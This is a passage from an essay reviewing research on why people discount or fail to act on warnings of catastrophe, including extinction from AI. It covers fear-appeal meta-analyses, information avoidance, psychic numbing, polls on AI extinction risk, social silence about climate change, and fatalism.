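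Witte and Mike Allen (2000) found that stronger fear appeals were more persuasive than weaker ones, but that strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses, as the model predicts. Messages were also more persuasive if they told people that the recommended action works. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, convert this benefit to a *d* of 0.28 for attitudes (11 studies), 0.34 for intentions (24 studies) and 0.26 for behaviour (12 studies). They criticize how Witte and Allen tested the combination of fear and efficacy, because the test used a standard analysis of variance instead of one designed for meta-analysis and didn't separate self-efficacy from response efficacy.

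*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who got the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group (50% would mean no effect). Messages that assured people they could do something effective had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for the others. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

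Frightening messages work somewhat better on average than mild ones, which suggests that fear doesn't usually make people turn away. But only 71 of the 248 samples in the meta-analysis included a measure of how frightened people were. It is also less informative about extreme fear. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison between very frightening and moderately frightening messages, the difference was −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24), so a lot of extra fear may make no difference, help a bit or do some harm.

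Bigsby and Albarracín looked more closely at what messages told people about the remedy. They combined 158 comparisons, covering 19,736 people, and counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes.

| What the frightening message told people | Comparisons | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| The remedy works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| The remedy may not work | 17 | 0.23 |
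| The remedy is easy to carry out | 44 | 0.29 |
| Nothing about how easy it is | 104 | 0.31 |
| The remedy is hard to carry out | 10 | 0.09 |

Telling people that the remedy works made a difference, but telling them that it was easy apparently didn't. This seems to conflict with Witte's model, which says that people need to believe both. However, only one of the 84 manuscripts reported an experiment that varied information about ease on its own. Perhaps, too, most people already know they can get vaccinated but are less sure that it will protect them.

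The messages that cast doubt on the remedy come closest to a warning about a danger nobody can avert. Even these didn't backfire on average, but there were few of them, and many of their readers probably still had other ways to protect themselves. For example, one message warned people that they could catch HIV even while using a condom, which might frighten them into taking other precautions.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, blame the conflicting results in this field on flawed methods. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, not what they said they would do. In the six studies that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (effect size 0.31), and greater efficacy changed it only when the threat was high (0.71). Peters and colleagues conclude that campaigners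 should use threats only if pilot studies show that their campaign raises efficacy.

Gerjo Kok, Peters and Ruiter have a good case for measuring behaviour, because people can easily say they plan to floss and then not do it. But six studies are very few, and they found only that threats had no effect without efficacy, not that threats drove people away. Researchers are still arguing about it. When the three and others restated their case in 2018, other researchers published at least seven comments on it, which *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists.

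### From vaccinations to catastrophes

About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis concerned health. A smoker can greatly reduce her own risk by quitting, whatever other smokers do. A person worried about AI can write to a politician or give money to researchers, but that barely changes the danger she faces. Her efforts matter only if many others join in, so she has to judge what they will do as well as what she can do.

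Witte meant the model to apply more widely. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) says that people facing environmental risks also try to control either the danger or their fear. The evidence on such risks is thin. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 for environmental topics, from 11 comparisons with 2,228 people. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for messages about the environment and society, from 13 samples. Their figure may be higher because they included attitudes, which may be easier to change than behaviour. Neither figure suggests that people turned away from the warnings, but the lower one suggests that they hardly acted on them.

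A more basic problem with using these studies to explain why people dismiss catastrophe is that most of them measured whether people wanted to follow advice, not whether they believed in the danger. Someone may know that smoking kills and still light a cigarette, so a failed health warning doesn't mean that fear changed what anyone believed. Even the evidence about following advice is mostly about intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to information about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

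The experiments also make it hard for people to turn away. A volunteer who has agreed to read a leaflet will usually read it, but at home she could throw it away unread. Similarly, anyone who found the subject of AI unbearable presumably skipped Nate Soares's talk at Harvard.

### Avoiding information

In *Information Avoidance* (2017), Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein review the ways people avoid information. They count avoidance as active only if a person knows that the information exists and would pass it up even if it were free. Someone who hasn't read a book about AI because she has never heard of it, or has no time to read it, isn't avoiding it in this sense. People can avoid information by not looking at it, paying little attention to it, interpreting it conveniently or forgetting it.

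Standard economic theory has trouble explaining why people avoid information, because a person who is free to ignore a fact should rarely be worse off for knowing it. But beliefs can make people happy or miserable directly. A patient may put off a test so she can spend the summer hoping she is well.

In the best-known example, Niklas Karlsson, Loewenstein and Duane Seppi (2009) found that Scandinavian and American investors checked their accounts more often when the market was rising than when it was flat or falling. The researchers called this the "ostrich effect". Loewenstein and Seppi later found, with Nachum Sicherman and Stephen Utkus (2016), that log-ins to American retirement accounts fell by 9.5% after the market declined.

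Not all investors behave this way. Svetlana Gherzi and colleagues (2014) found that a group of British investors checked their portfolios more after both gains and losses, and suggested that these investors were more like meerkats than ostriches. An investor who doesn't check her portfolio after a loss also isn't necessarily afraid to look. She may have already decided to wait for prices to recover, in which case knowing her balance wouldn't help her decide anything.

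An investor who avoids checking her portfolio after the market falls knows or suspects that it has fallen, and is putting off finding out how much she has lost. Similarly, a person may refuse to read about AI because she thinks the argument could be right. If she were sure it was nonsense, she would have nothing to fear from reading it.

Huntington's disease is a closer parallel to a danger that nobody can avert. It is a fatal brain disease with no cure, and the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show whether someone has the mutation, but Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013) found that fewer than 10% of Americans at risk took it before they had symptoms. Those who hadn't taken it were too optimistic about their chances, and they made decisions about work, savings and children much as if they didn't have the disease, unlike people who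 knew they did.

This is some of the better evidence that people turn away from a terrible prospect when they can do nothing about it, and that their beliefs then become more comforting. It doesn't show that fear caused the optimism, since people who feel healthy or hopeful may see less reason to take the test. Declining the test may also be sensible. A person may prefer to enjoy twenty good years without knowing, and her choice need not harm anyone else. That defence is less persuasive for dangers that people could reduce by acting together, because each person's ignorance then makes things worse for everyone else.

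### Nuclear war and psychic numbing

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton did much to shape the idea that people can't face a technological catastrophe. In 1962 he interviewed survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Many told him that they had seen people dying around them and understood what was happening, but had quickly stopped feeling anything. He called this "psychic numbing". The numbing probably helped them keep going, since a person who felt the full horror might have been unable to walk out of the city.

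Lifton later applied the term to people who had never seen a nuclear explosion. He thought the public and its leaders were also numb to nuclear weapons, and in a 1982 article he urged them to confront what the weapons could do. In 1987 the psychiatrist Thomas Wear went further and proposed a "nuclear denial disorder", whose signs included an apathetic, business-as-usual attitude to the threat of annihilation.

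Lifton's interviews with survivors who had been among corpses are good evidence that extreme horror can shut down feeling, but they don't show that this has happened to an office worker who seldom thinks about missiles. She may never have felt the horror, and the two cases would look the same from the outside.

The psychologist Susan Fiske (1987) reviewed surveys in which ordinary Americans typically said that a nuclear war was fairly unlikely, but that it would be horrific and they wouldn't survive it. Yet most seldom thought or worried about it, and very few did anything to prevent it. Fiske suggested that the danger had little to do with daily life and that people doubted they could influence it, though repression is also a possible explanation. People who campaigned against nuclear weapons tended to have more faith that citizens could change government policy.

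Fiske's explanations fit what happened in the early 1980s at least as well as numbing does. Campaigners proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their arsenals, which gave people a simple demand to support, and in June 1982 up to a million people rallied in New York. If numbness had been the main obstacle, it would be odd for so many people to have overcome it at once. Witte's model can explain the rally, because the freeze offered people a way to deal with the danger. But so can the simpler idea that people turn out when the news is alarming and they have a clear demand to support.

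Wiggins (2026) gives a similar explanation for AI in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* He asks readers to imagine a new kind of nuclear power that is cheap and abundant but has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and he thinks most people would hold off. He suggests that people don't react to AI this way because they judge risks by how they feel, and AI mostly feels like something that makes life a bit easier. A 10% probability brings nothing to mind, unlike the word "nuclear", which makes people think of bombs and meltdowns.

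Wiggins writes about the psychology of investing and offers no data on AI. He also takes the 10% as given in his thought experiment, whereas many people don't believe such numbers about AI. His explanation still deserves as much attention as the popular one, which is nearly the opposite. A vivid account of the danger should make people turn away even more if they are already too frightened, but it should make them listen if, as Wiggins thinks, they aren't frightened enough. He expects that a long power cut or a serious data breach caused by AI would change how people see the risk. The research on fear appeals fits his view better, since frightening messages usually do some good, although none of the messages studied was about the end of the world.

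### Reminders of death

Terror management theory offers another reason to expect people to turn away. According to this theory, people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to their culture's values and their sense of self-worth. When reminded of death, they first push the thought aside and later defend their values more strongly. An engineer who believes in technological progress might therefore leave a talk about extinction more attached to progress than before.

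The evidence for the theory looks weaker than it once did. A 2010 meta-analysis by Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher covered 277 experiments and found a fairly large average effect. Richard Klein and colleagues (2022) later repeated a classic 1994 experiment in a project called Many Labs 4. In the original, American students wrote about either their own death or watching television, then rated two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. Those who had written about death favoured the patriotic writer more strongly. The new study used data from 1,550 people at 17 laboratories and found no such effect, even where the original researchers had advised on the procedure.

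Three defenders of the theory, Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, objected that some laboratories had tested fewer people than planned. They reported that the effect did appear among the laboratories that had tested the planned number and followed the original researchers' advice. Julia Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data in many ways and found mostly evidence against the effect. One failed replication can't refute every experiment on the theory, but 277 experiments are weaker evidence than they seem if researchers published only the ones that worked.

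Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the theory on fear appeals that mentioned death. It predicts that mentioning death will make a message more effective if it recommends something good for people's self-esteem, such as dieting, and less effective if it recommends giving up something that boosts self-esteem, such as tanning. For the first kind of advice, the average effect was 0.39 with a mention of death and 0.22 without. For the second, it was −0.11 with a mention of death and 0.48 without. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but the confidence intervals overlapped and one of the averages came from only six samples. The researchers concluded that the data didn't support the theory. The data are also weak evidence against it, and for now the theory is a poor basis for explaining anyone's response to an argument about AI.

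### Do 80% of people show "normalcy bias"?

Normalcy bias is the tendency to disbelieve or play down warnings of a disaster. Popular accounts often say that about 80% of people show it when disaster strikes, so it might seem to explain why so few people worry about AI.

People sometimes cite a 2013 io9 article by Esther Inglis-Arkell for the normalcy bias figure, but the article drew on other people's writing about disasters, and the number probably has an older origin. In 1951 the psychiatrist James Tyhurst, who had studied people caught in fires and a flood, estimated that up to three-quarters of them were stunned and bewildered when the disaster hit, while between 12% and 25% stayed cool and collected. The psychologist John Leach later gave similar estimates. In his popular book *The Survivors Club* (2009), Ben Sherwood turned these into a "10-80-10" rule, in which 80% of people are stunned.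 The resemblance doesn't prove that the normalcy bias figure comes from these estimates, but a better candidate is hard to find.

If the figure comes from Tyhurst, it is a rough estimate of how people react in the minutes when a disaster strikes. A person who stands dazed in a burning building may know very well that things aren't normal. The estimate also has no bearing on how people judge a warning about the coming decades.

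There is better evidence that people hesitate before they act on a warning. The sociologist Thomas Drabek found that most people who are told to evacuate check with four or more sources before deciding what to do. At least 70% of survivors of the September 11 attacks spoke with others before they left. People who check with others like this are seeking information rather than avoiding it, though writers often call this normalcy bias too, and the delay can be fatal. Someone who hears that AI may cause a catastrophe can take much longer to decide what to do, and may well start by finding out whether her friends and colleagues seem worried.

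## Why do people who accept the danger carry on as before?

Some people agree when they hear that AI may destroy humanity. In a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) poll of 1,770 American adults, 20% said it was very likely that AI would do so at some point in the future and 34% said it was somewhat likely, a total of 53% after rounding. Presumably hardly any of them have rearranged their lives because of it. Cohen would call this implicatory denial, in which a person accepts a fact but not what follows from it. That diagnosis applies only if these people believe what they told the pollster, and if accepting the danger gives someone in their position reason to live much differently.

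### What people tell pollsters

Concern has probably grown. In April 2023, YouGov found 46% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico in September 2026, after several current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and another 46% saw a significant or moderate risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released two weeks later, found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Because the pollsters asked different questions, it is unclear how much of the rise is real.

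Few of these people treat AI as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken just before the summer of 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, while about 2% thought it likely and did name AI. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter named it as a top issue.

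One possible reason is that the answers don't mean much. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, only 47% said AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least one person in twenty thought AI would probably destroy humanity but didn't call its effect mostly negative. 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for people to control, so at least 24% said both. These two answers don't quite contradict each other, particularly if "somewhat likely" means something like a 30% chance to the people who gave them, but they don't suggest a worked-out view.

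Many people who are worried do want something done. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. These are also answers to a pollster, which take no effort to give. But in the midterm elections of November 2026, some voters did act on a question about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, although not the most crucial issue, and that big majorities opposed having one in their community. Data centres use a lot of electricity and are built near people's homes, and local politicians can stop them.

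Some AI researchers, like members of the public, accept the danger and carry on. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was asked, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction from AI or something equally bad. The survey recruited people who publish AI research, so most of them had evidently not given it up.

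### How likely would extinction have to be?

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, tried to find out why people don't give the matter a higher priority. They asked about extinction from any cause, not just AI. One explanation is that people think it extremely unlikely, and another is that they wouldn't mind it much. Neither fits the answers from their first two samples, 185 Americans and 143 people in China:

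| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Say extinction within 100 years would be bad | 69% | 70% |
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction this century | 5% | 15% |
| Median chance needed to make preventing it society's top priority | 30% | 40% |
| Gave a needed chance above their own estimate | 71% | 64% |

The differences between the two countries could be due to chance. Most of the Americans also didn't think the problem was hopeless, since 92% said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. They thought the world should spend 11% of its income on this and guessed that it spent 2%.

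A 30% threshold for treating extinction as the most important risk looks very high under expected value theory, which multiplies probabilities by stakes. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Car crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or fewer than 100 million over the rest of the century at that rate. But the best use of money also depends on how much risk it would remove, so a society could reasonably spend first on a smaller danger that it knows how to prevent. Still, few people would defend a threshold of 30%, and Coleman and colleagues say it is unclear why people chose such high figures.

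The figure may not describe a settled view. When the researchers asked the same Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general", 63% agreed. Yet 71% gave an estimate of the chance of extinction that was lower than the chance they said would be needed to make it the highest priority. At least a third of the sample must have given both answers.

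Extinction did worse when Coleman and colleagues had 251 other Americans rank eight issues against each other. On average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. But the ranks people gave it had a standard deviation of 2.73, and spreading them evenly over all eight places would give only about 2.3, so many people must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom. Asking why "people" give it a low priority may therefore be misleading, because a sizeable group apparently doesn't.

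### Two attempts to change priorities

Coleman and colleagues then ran two experiments. If people prioritize preventing extinction only when it seems likely enough, lowering the probability they require should lead them to give it higher priority.

In the first experiment, with 1,000 Americans, researchers asked half the participants how likely a risk of killing everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become society's top priority. These participants then answered the same question about a risk to everyone in the world, while the other half answered only the question about the world. Thinking about the city first lowered the median answer for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when both groups weighed preventing extinction against healthcare, education, law and order, transport and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour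 preventing extinction), the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, which wasn't a statistically significant difference.

Coleman and colleagues take this as some evidence that people don't set their priorities by comparing the two probabilities. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because few people crossed their own threshold. The share who demanded a higher chance than they estimated fell only from 75% to 63%. Even if each of the additional 12% or so had moved a whole point towards preventing extinction, the average would have risen by only about 0.12, and it did rise by 0.10. The result therefore fits the idea that priorities follow from people's estimates about as well as the idea that they don't.

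In the second experiment, with 568 Americans, half took 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. They learned to estimate an event's probability and harm, then multiply the two. One example was a volcano that probably wouldn't erupt but could kill thousands if nobody prepared. Most learned the method, with 85% getting at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told the trained group to use it for the questions about extinction.

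The training didn't change people's priorities, which averaged −0.69 with it and −0.68 without it. It also didn't significantly change the chance they demanded, with medians of 20% and 22%. But it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, so the share for whom extinction wasn't likely enough rose from 61% to 77%, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps practising with small probabilities led people to choose smaller ones, or perhaps the training made them replace a careless answer with a more considered one. If the second explanation is right, ten minutes of thought would lower some of the alarming estimates in surveys.

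Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. But participants in the first experiment leaned slightly towards preventing extinction and those in the second leaned slightly away from it, a gap of more than a point on similar scales. The experiments asked the questions in a different order and described the risk differently. Either difference may explain the gap, though neither should affect a firmly fixed priority.

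### Extinction and near-extinction

Perhaps people don't see how much would be lost. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares three futures: one without a catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80% of people, and one in which it kills everyone. Nearly everybody agrees that the first is best and the last is worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

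Judged by deaths alone, the step from no catastrophe to one that kills 6.4 billion people is bigger than the step from there to extinction, which kills another 1.6 billion. Parfit thought the second step was much bigger, because the survivors of the lesser catastrophe could rebuild and might have descendants far into the future, and extinction would prevent all those lives. Schubert and colleagues asked people in Britain and the United States which step was bigger, and changed the details for some of them. The table gives the share who chose the second step, among those who had ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst.

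| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children, but kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, and the text asks readers to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and humanity would otherwise have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and don't think much about the distant future unless someone mentions it. People who devote themselves to reducing existential risk consistently thought, without being prompted, that the difference between most people dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and most people dying. So when one of them says "extinction", she may mean the loss of everything humanity could have become, while her listener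 pictures a great many deaths.

This can explain why a listener is less alarmed than the speaker, but not why she ranks extinction below homelessness or law and order. Eight billion deaths would be by far the worst thing that had ever happened, even to someone who gives no weight to future generations. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people on average considered work to reduce the risk of extinction somewhat more important to fund than education, healthcare and social security. Coleman and colleagues got roughly the reverse ranking, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on either result.

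### Scope insensitivity

People may also carry on as before because their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People may picture one bird with oil on its feathers, however many birds are at risk.

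Another explanation is that people thought in proportions. The survey told them that these numbers were much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, which all sound small. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found the same habit with human lives. People valued an aid programme that would save 4,500 refugees more highly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. Richard Carson (1997) reviewed many surveys like the one about birds and found that in most of them people did offer more for more of a good, though often not much more.

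A habit of thinking in proportions doesn't easily explain the response to extinction, because extinction would kill 100% of people. A better explanation seems to be that people can't picture the victims. Many people can picture a neighbour who can't afford a doctor, but "everyone" is harder to picture. The experiment with the city supports this a little. People demanded a lower chance of extinction when they had a smaller disaster to compare it with, though they only halved the figure for a disaster that would kill 8,000 times as many people.

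### A town that didn't talk about the weather

People usually decide what to worry about in company, though surveys question them one at a time. To study how this works, the sociologist Kari Norgaard spent the winter of 2000–2001 in a small town in western Norway, which she calls Bygdaby in *Living in Denial* (2011). The first snow came about two months late that year. People couldn't fish through the ice, and the ski resort had to make artificial snow. Newspapers linked the warm winter to climate change, and the residents, who were well educated and followed politics, accepted that climate change was real. Yet they didn't write letters to the editor about it, press their politicians or use less fuel.

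Norgaard found that unspoken rules kept climate change out of everyday life. People could remark on the strange weather, and someone might mention climate change, but others would nod and the talk would move on. The subject was too gloomy for a social evening, and at political meetings people discussed local matters. Other rules concerned feelings. Adults were supposed to stay calm and in control, and teachers thought they should leave their pupils hopeful. People also had stock phrases, such as that Norway is a small country or that America is much worse, which helped relieve discomfort in a country that owed much of its wealth to oil and gas.

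On this account, everyone in a town can know about the problem and never bring it up, because each person is following ordinary good manners. Nobody has to lie or suppress a belief. The same thing can happen at a dinner where someone mentions that AI may kill everyone. The others agree that it's frightening, and the conversation moves on when the waiter arrives.

Norgaard's evidence is good enough to rule out ignorance as the explanation for the residents' silence, since they were informed and said in interviews that they were worried. It is less clear that the silence explains their inaction. People don't say much about their pensions at parties either, but they still pay into them. Perhaps the residents said little about climate change because they saw nothing useful to do about it. Norgaard studied one town over one winter, which isn't enough to show whether the silence or the inaction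 came first. The residents may also have cared less than they told her, because an interviewer who asks about climate change invites people to sound worried.

In *Climate of Silence* (2016), Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim tested whether people who worry about climate change keep quiet because they wrongly think others don't share their concern, a mistake called pluralistic ignorance. In their first study, students who underestimated other students' concern said they were less willing to discuss the subject than students who judged it accurately. In the second, the researchers corrected the mistake, and concerned students became more willing to talk. The students seem to have been afraid of looking incompetent rather than of being disliked.

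The second study is stronger because the researchers changed what people believed about others and then saw a change in what those people were willing to do. But it measured only whether people were willing to talk about the danger, not whether they did, and someone who talks about a danger may still do nothing about it. The idea also applies to AI only if people underestimate how many others are worried. A survey could easily check this, and after a month of headlines about polls, it might find that they don't.

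Silence can also change what people believe. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When they were with two people whom the experimenters had told to ignore it, only 10% did. Those who didn't report it mostly decided that it was steam or something else harmless. It was reasonable to treat the others' calm as evidence, since people usually react to a fire. Such evidence misleads only if the others are calm because they are watching one another. Somebody who sees colleagues read about extinction and then go to lunch may make the same inference and no longer accept the danger by the next day.

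### Believing something without expecting it

Joseph Carlsmith, who has written an argument about power-seeking AI, describes the gap between belief and action from his own experience. In *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (2023), he writes that he took the danger seriously for years, though it seldom felt real to him. It began to feel more real when he saw how capable language models had become, even though he had, on reflection, expected such systems.

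He thinks people can often see such a change coming, and that when they can, they should make it now. Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. She thinks it is 50% likely that by 2030 an AI will be able to run a large company without help. If that happens, she expects to put the chance of catastrophe at 15%, and if it doesn't, at 1%. The average of 15% and 1% is 8%, so her answers are inconsistent. Either she should say 8% today, or she is wrong about how she would react.

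A person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. She can expect to learn a lot without knowing which way it will move her, but if she expects to become more worried on average, she is ignoring evidence she already has. By the same rule, someone who puts the risk at 1% can't consistently think there is more than a 2% chance that she will one day reasonably put it at 50%, because 2% of 50% is already 1%.

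The argument applies to estimates of danger, but people may expect their feelings to change for other reasons. A parachutist knows she will be much more frightened at the open door of the plane than she was at breakfast, but that doesn't mean she has underestimated the danger. Likewise, someone who expects to be terrified when machines run large companies hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk. The same reasoning also works in the other direction, so people who expect to feel relaxed about advanced AI after using it for a few years without trouble could relax somewhat today.

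Carlsmith's account still fits some of the polling. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and he compares it to abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States, was unpopular in advance, but surveys hardly showed how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, worried that only a crisis would make voters care about AI. A voter who expects such a crisis and knows she would want strict rules afterwards has a reason to want them beforehand.

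### Explanations that need no denial

Some people may also carry on as before because they don't fully believe what they tell pollsters. Saying that AI will destroy humanity has no consequences for the respondent, so people may use the answer to express dislike of technology companies, whose leaders 74% of Americans trust little or not at all, according to a Quinnipiac University poll. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) found that Democrats and Republicans gave very different answers to factual questions, but the gap shrank sharply when the researchers paid for correct answers and for admitting ignorance. Pollsters can't use this method for predictions of extinction, because no one would be alive to be paid if the predictions came true.

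Another reason is that many people think they owe more to those who need help now. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't look closely at how people weigh the living against future generations. This sense of duty would explain why someone puts poverty first if she thinks of extinction as a problem for people who haven't been born. It is a less convincing explanation if she thinks extinction may happen this century, since most of the victims might already be alive. She would then have to believe that certain harms to living people come before uncertain ones, as many people do in ordinary life.

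The chance may also be too small to change how a person lives. A 5% risk of extinction spread evenly over 75 years is about 0.07% a year. A forty-year-old American already has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying in the coming year, and she still goes to work and books holidays. If extinction mattered to her only because she would die in it, she would have no reason to live very differently. This doesn't explain why someone who expects extinction within ten years would carry on as before.

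Finally, one person can do little. Participants in the study by Coleman and colleagues rated how far different actors could reduce the risk of extinction on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments got 5.8, companies 4.9 and ordinary citizens 3.0, the lowest score of the six. Suppose that 100 million people, by making some effort, could together cut the risk from 5% to 4%. If they all contribute equally, each of them lowers it by one ten-billionth. For a selfish person that is worth nothing. But one ten-billionth of eight billion lives is 0.8 of a life, so someone who cared equally about everyone would have nearly as much reason to make the effort as if it would save a person for certain. Whether she should depends on whether the effort would really reduce the risk, and a person may well doubt that. (Some go further and believe that nothing anyone does will make a difference.)

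### How to tell the explanations apart

These explanations can all be true of different people, or of the same person on different days. They do lead one to expect different things:

| If people carry on because... | ...then one would expect |
|---|---|
| their survey answers are cheap | lower estimates when they have time to think, and no link between their answers and their private decisions |
| they can't picture the number of deaths | similar concern about a risk to one country and a risk to the whole world |
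| the people around them are silent | more talk and action when they learn that others are worried |
| the danger doesn't feel real | more action after a vivid incident, even if their estimates stay the same |
| they put living people first | more concern if the likely victims are alive today |
| one person can do little | more willingness to act if many others promise to do the same |

Researchers could test most of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. For instance, they could ask people who say extinction is likely to sign a pledge to give $50 to safety research, which takes effect either at once or only if a million others sign. If far more people sign the second pledge, feeling powerless was part of the reason for doing nothing. If hardly anyone signs either pledge, that counts against powerlessness and somewhat in favour of the view that people say extinction is likely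 without really believing it, though some may just doubt that the research would help.

How much people save is one check on whether they mean what they say, because someone who thinks the world may end soon has less reason to save for old age. The economist Joel Slemrod (1986) found that Americans had saved less in years when the Doomsday Clock, on which a group of scientists shows how close they think the world is to nuclear disaster, stood nearer to midnight. This is suggestive, but the clock had not moved often and many other things affect saving. A better test would compare individuals, starting with the 17% who told Politico's pollster that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. If they pay as much into their pensions as similar people who see no danger, it will be hard to believe that they expect this to happen in their lifetimes. A researcher would first have to ask them when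 they expect it, because someone who expects it in 2500 still has reason to save.

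## What does believing that the outcome is inevitable do?

People who call a catastrophe inevitable may hold any of three easily confused beliefs. Suppose engineers warn a village that the dam above it could burst. Tom thinks it will burst whatever the village does, which is fatalism. Una thinks the village could repair the dam but won't, because nobody will vote for the taxes. Vera thinks only that she can't repair the dam by herself.

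If Tom is right, the village would waste any money it spent on repairs, though he would still have a good reason to move house. Una has a reason to campaign for the taxes, unless she is just as sure that campaigning would fail. Vera may not be worried, because she may expect the council to take care of it. She is also almost certainly right, while Tom and Una could easily be wrong.

Few people seem to be fatalists about human extinction. In the study by Coleman and colleagues, 92% of the American participants thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. But people in Una's or Vera's position often talk like Tom. "It's coming whatever anyone does" is quicker to say than "I doubt that governments will agree on anything in time", and people can start to confuse the two.

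### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers discussed an argument that leads from fate to doing nothing. Cicero, who presents it in *On Fate*, says they called it the "idle argument" because, in the translation on the Logic Museum website, "if we yielded to it we should live a life of absolute inaction". It concerns a sick person who is wondering whether to call a doctor:

1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
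2. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.

So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, so he couldn't object to premise 3. Instead, he argued that some events are fated only together with others. If the wrestler Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he is also fated to have an opponent. In the same way, the patient may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor, and then premise 1 is false, because she wouldn't have recovered without one.

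The idle argument confuses what will happen with what would happen if people acted differently. Someone could be certain that a smoker will die of lung cancer and still think the smoker would have lived if he had quit.

Some outcomes will happen whatever anyone does, such as the impact of a large asteroid that nobody has the means to deflect. A catastrophe caused by AI is different because people have to build the AI first. If it is fated, then so is a great deal of work by engineers, investors and officials. A fatalist about AI has to explain why those people couldn't do anything else, and the usual explanation is that others would take their places. Chrysippus has no answer to that, because his patient can call the doctor herself, but an engineer who is worried about AI can't make her company's competitors stop.

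In 1710, Gottfried Leibniz gave the name "the lazy reason" to the argument that effort is pointless because the future is already fixed. He thought people used it as an excuse for doing as they pleased. If so, people may adopt the belief after they have already decided not to act, which makes it hard to find out what effect the belief itself has.

### Expecting the world to end

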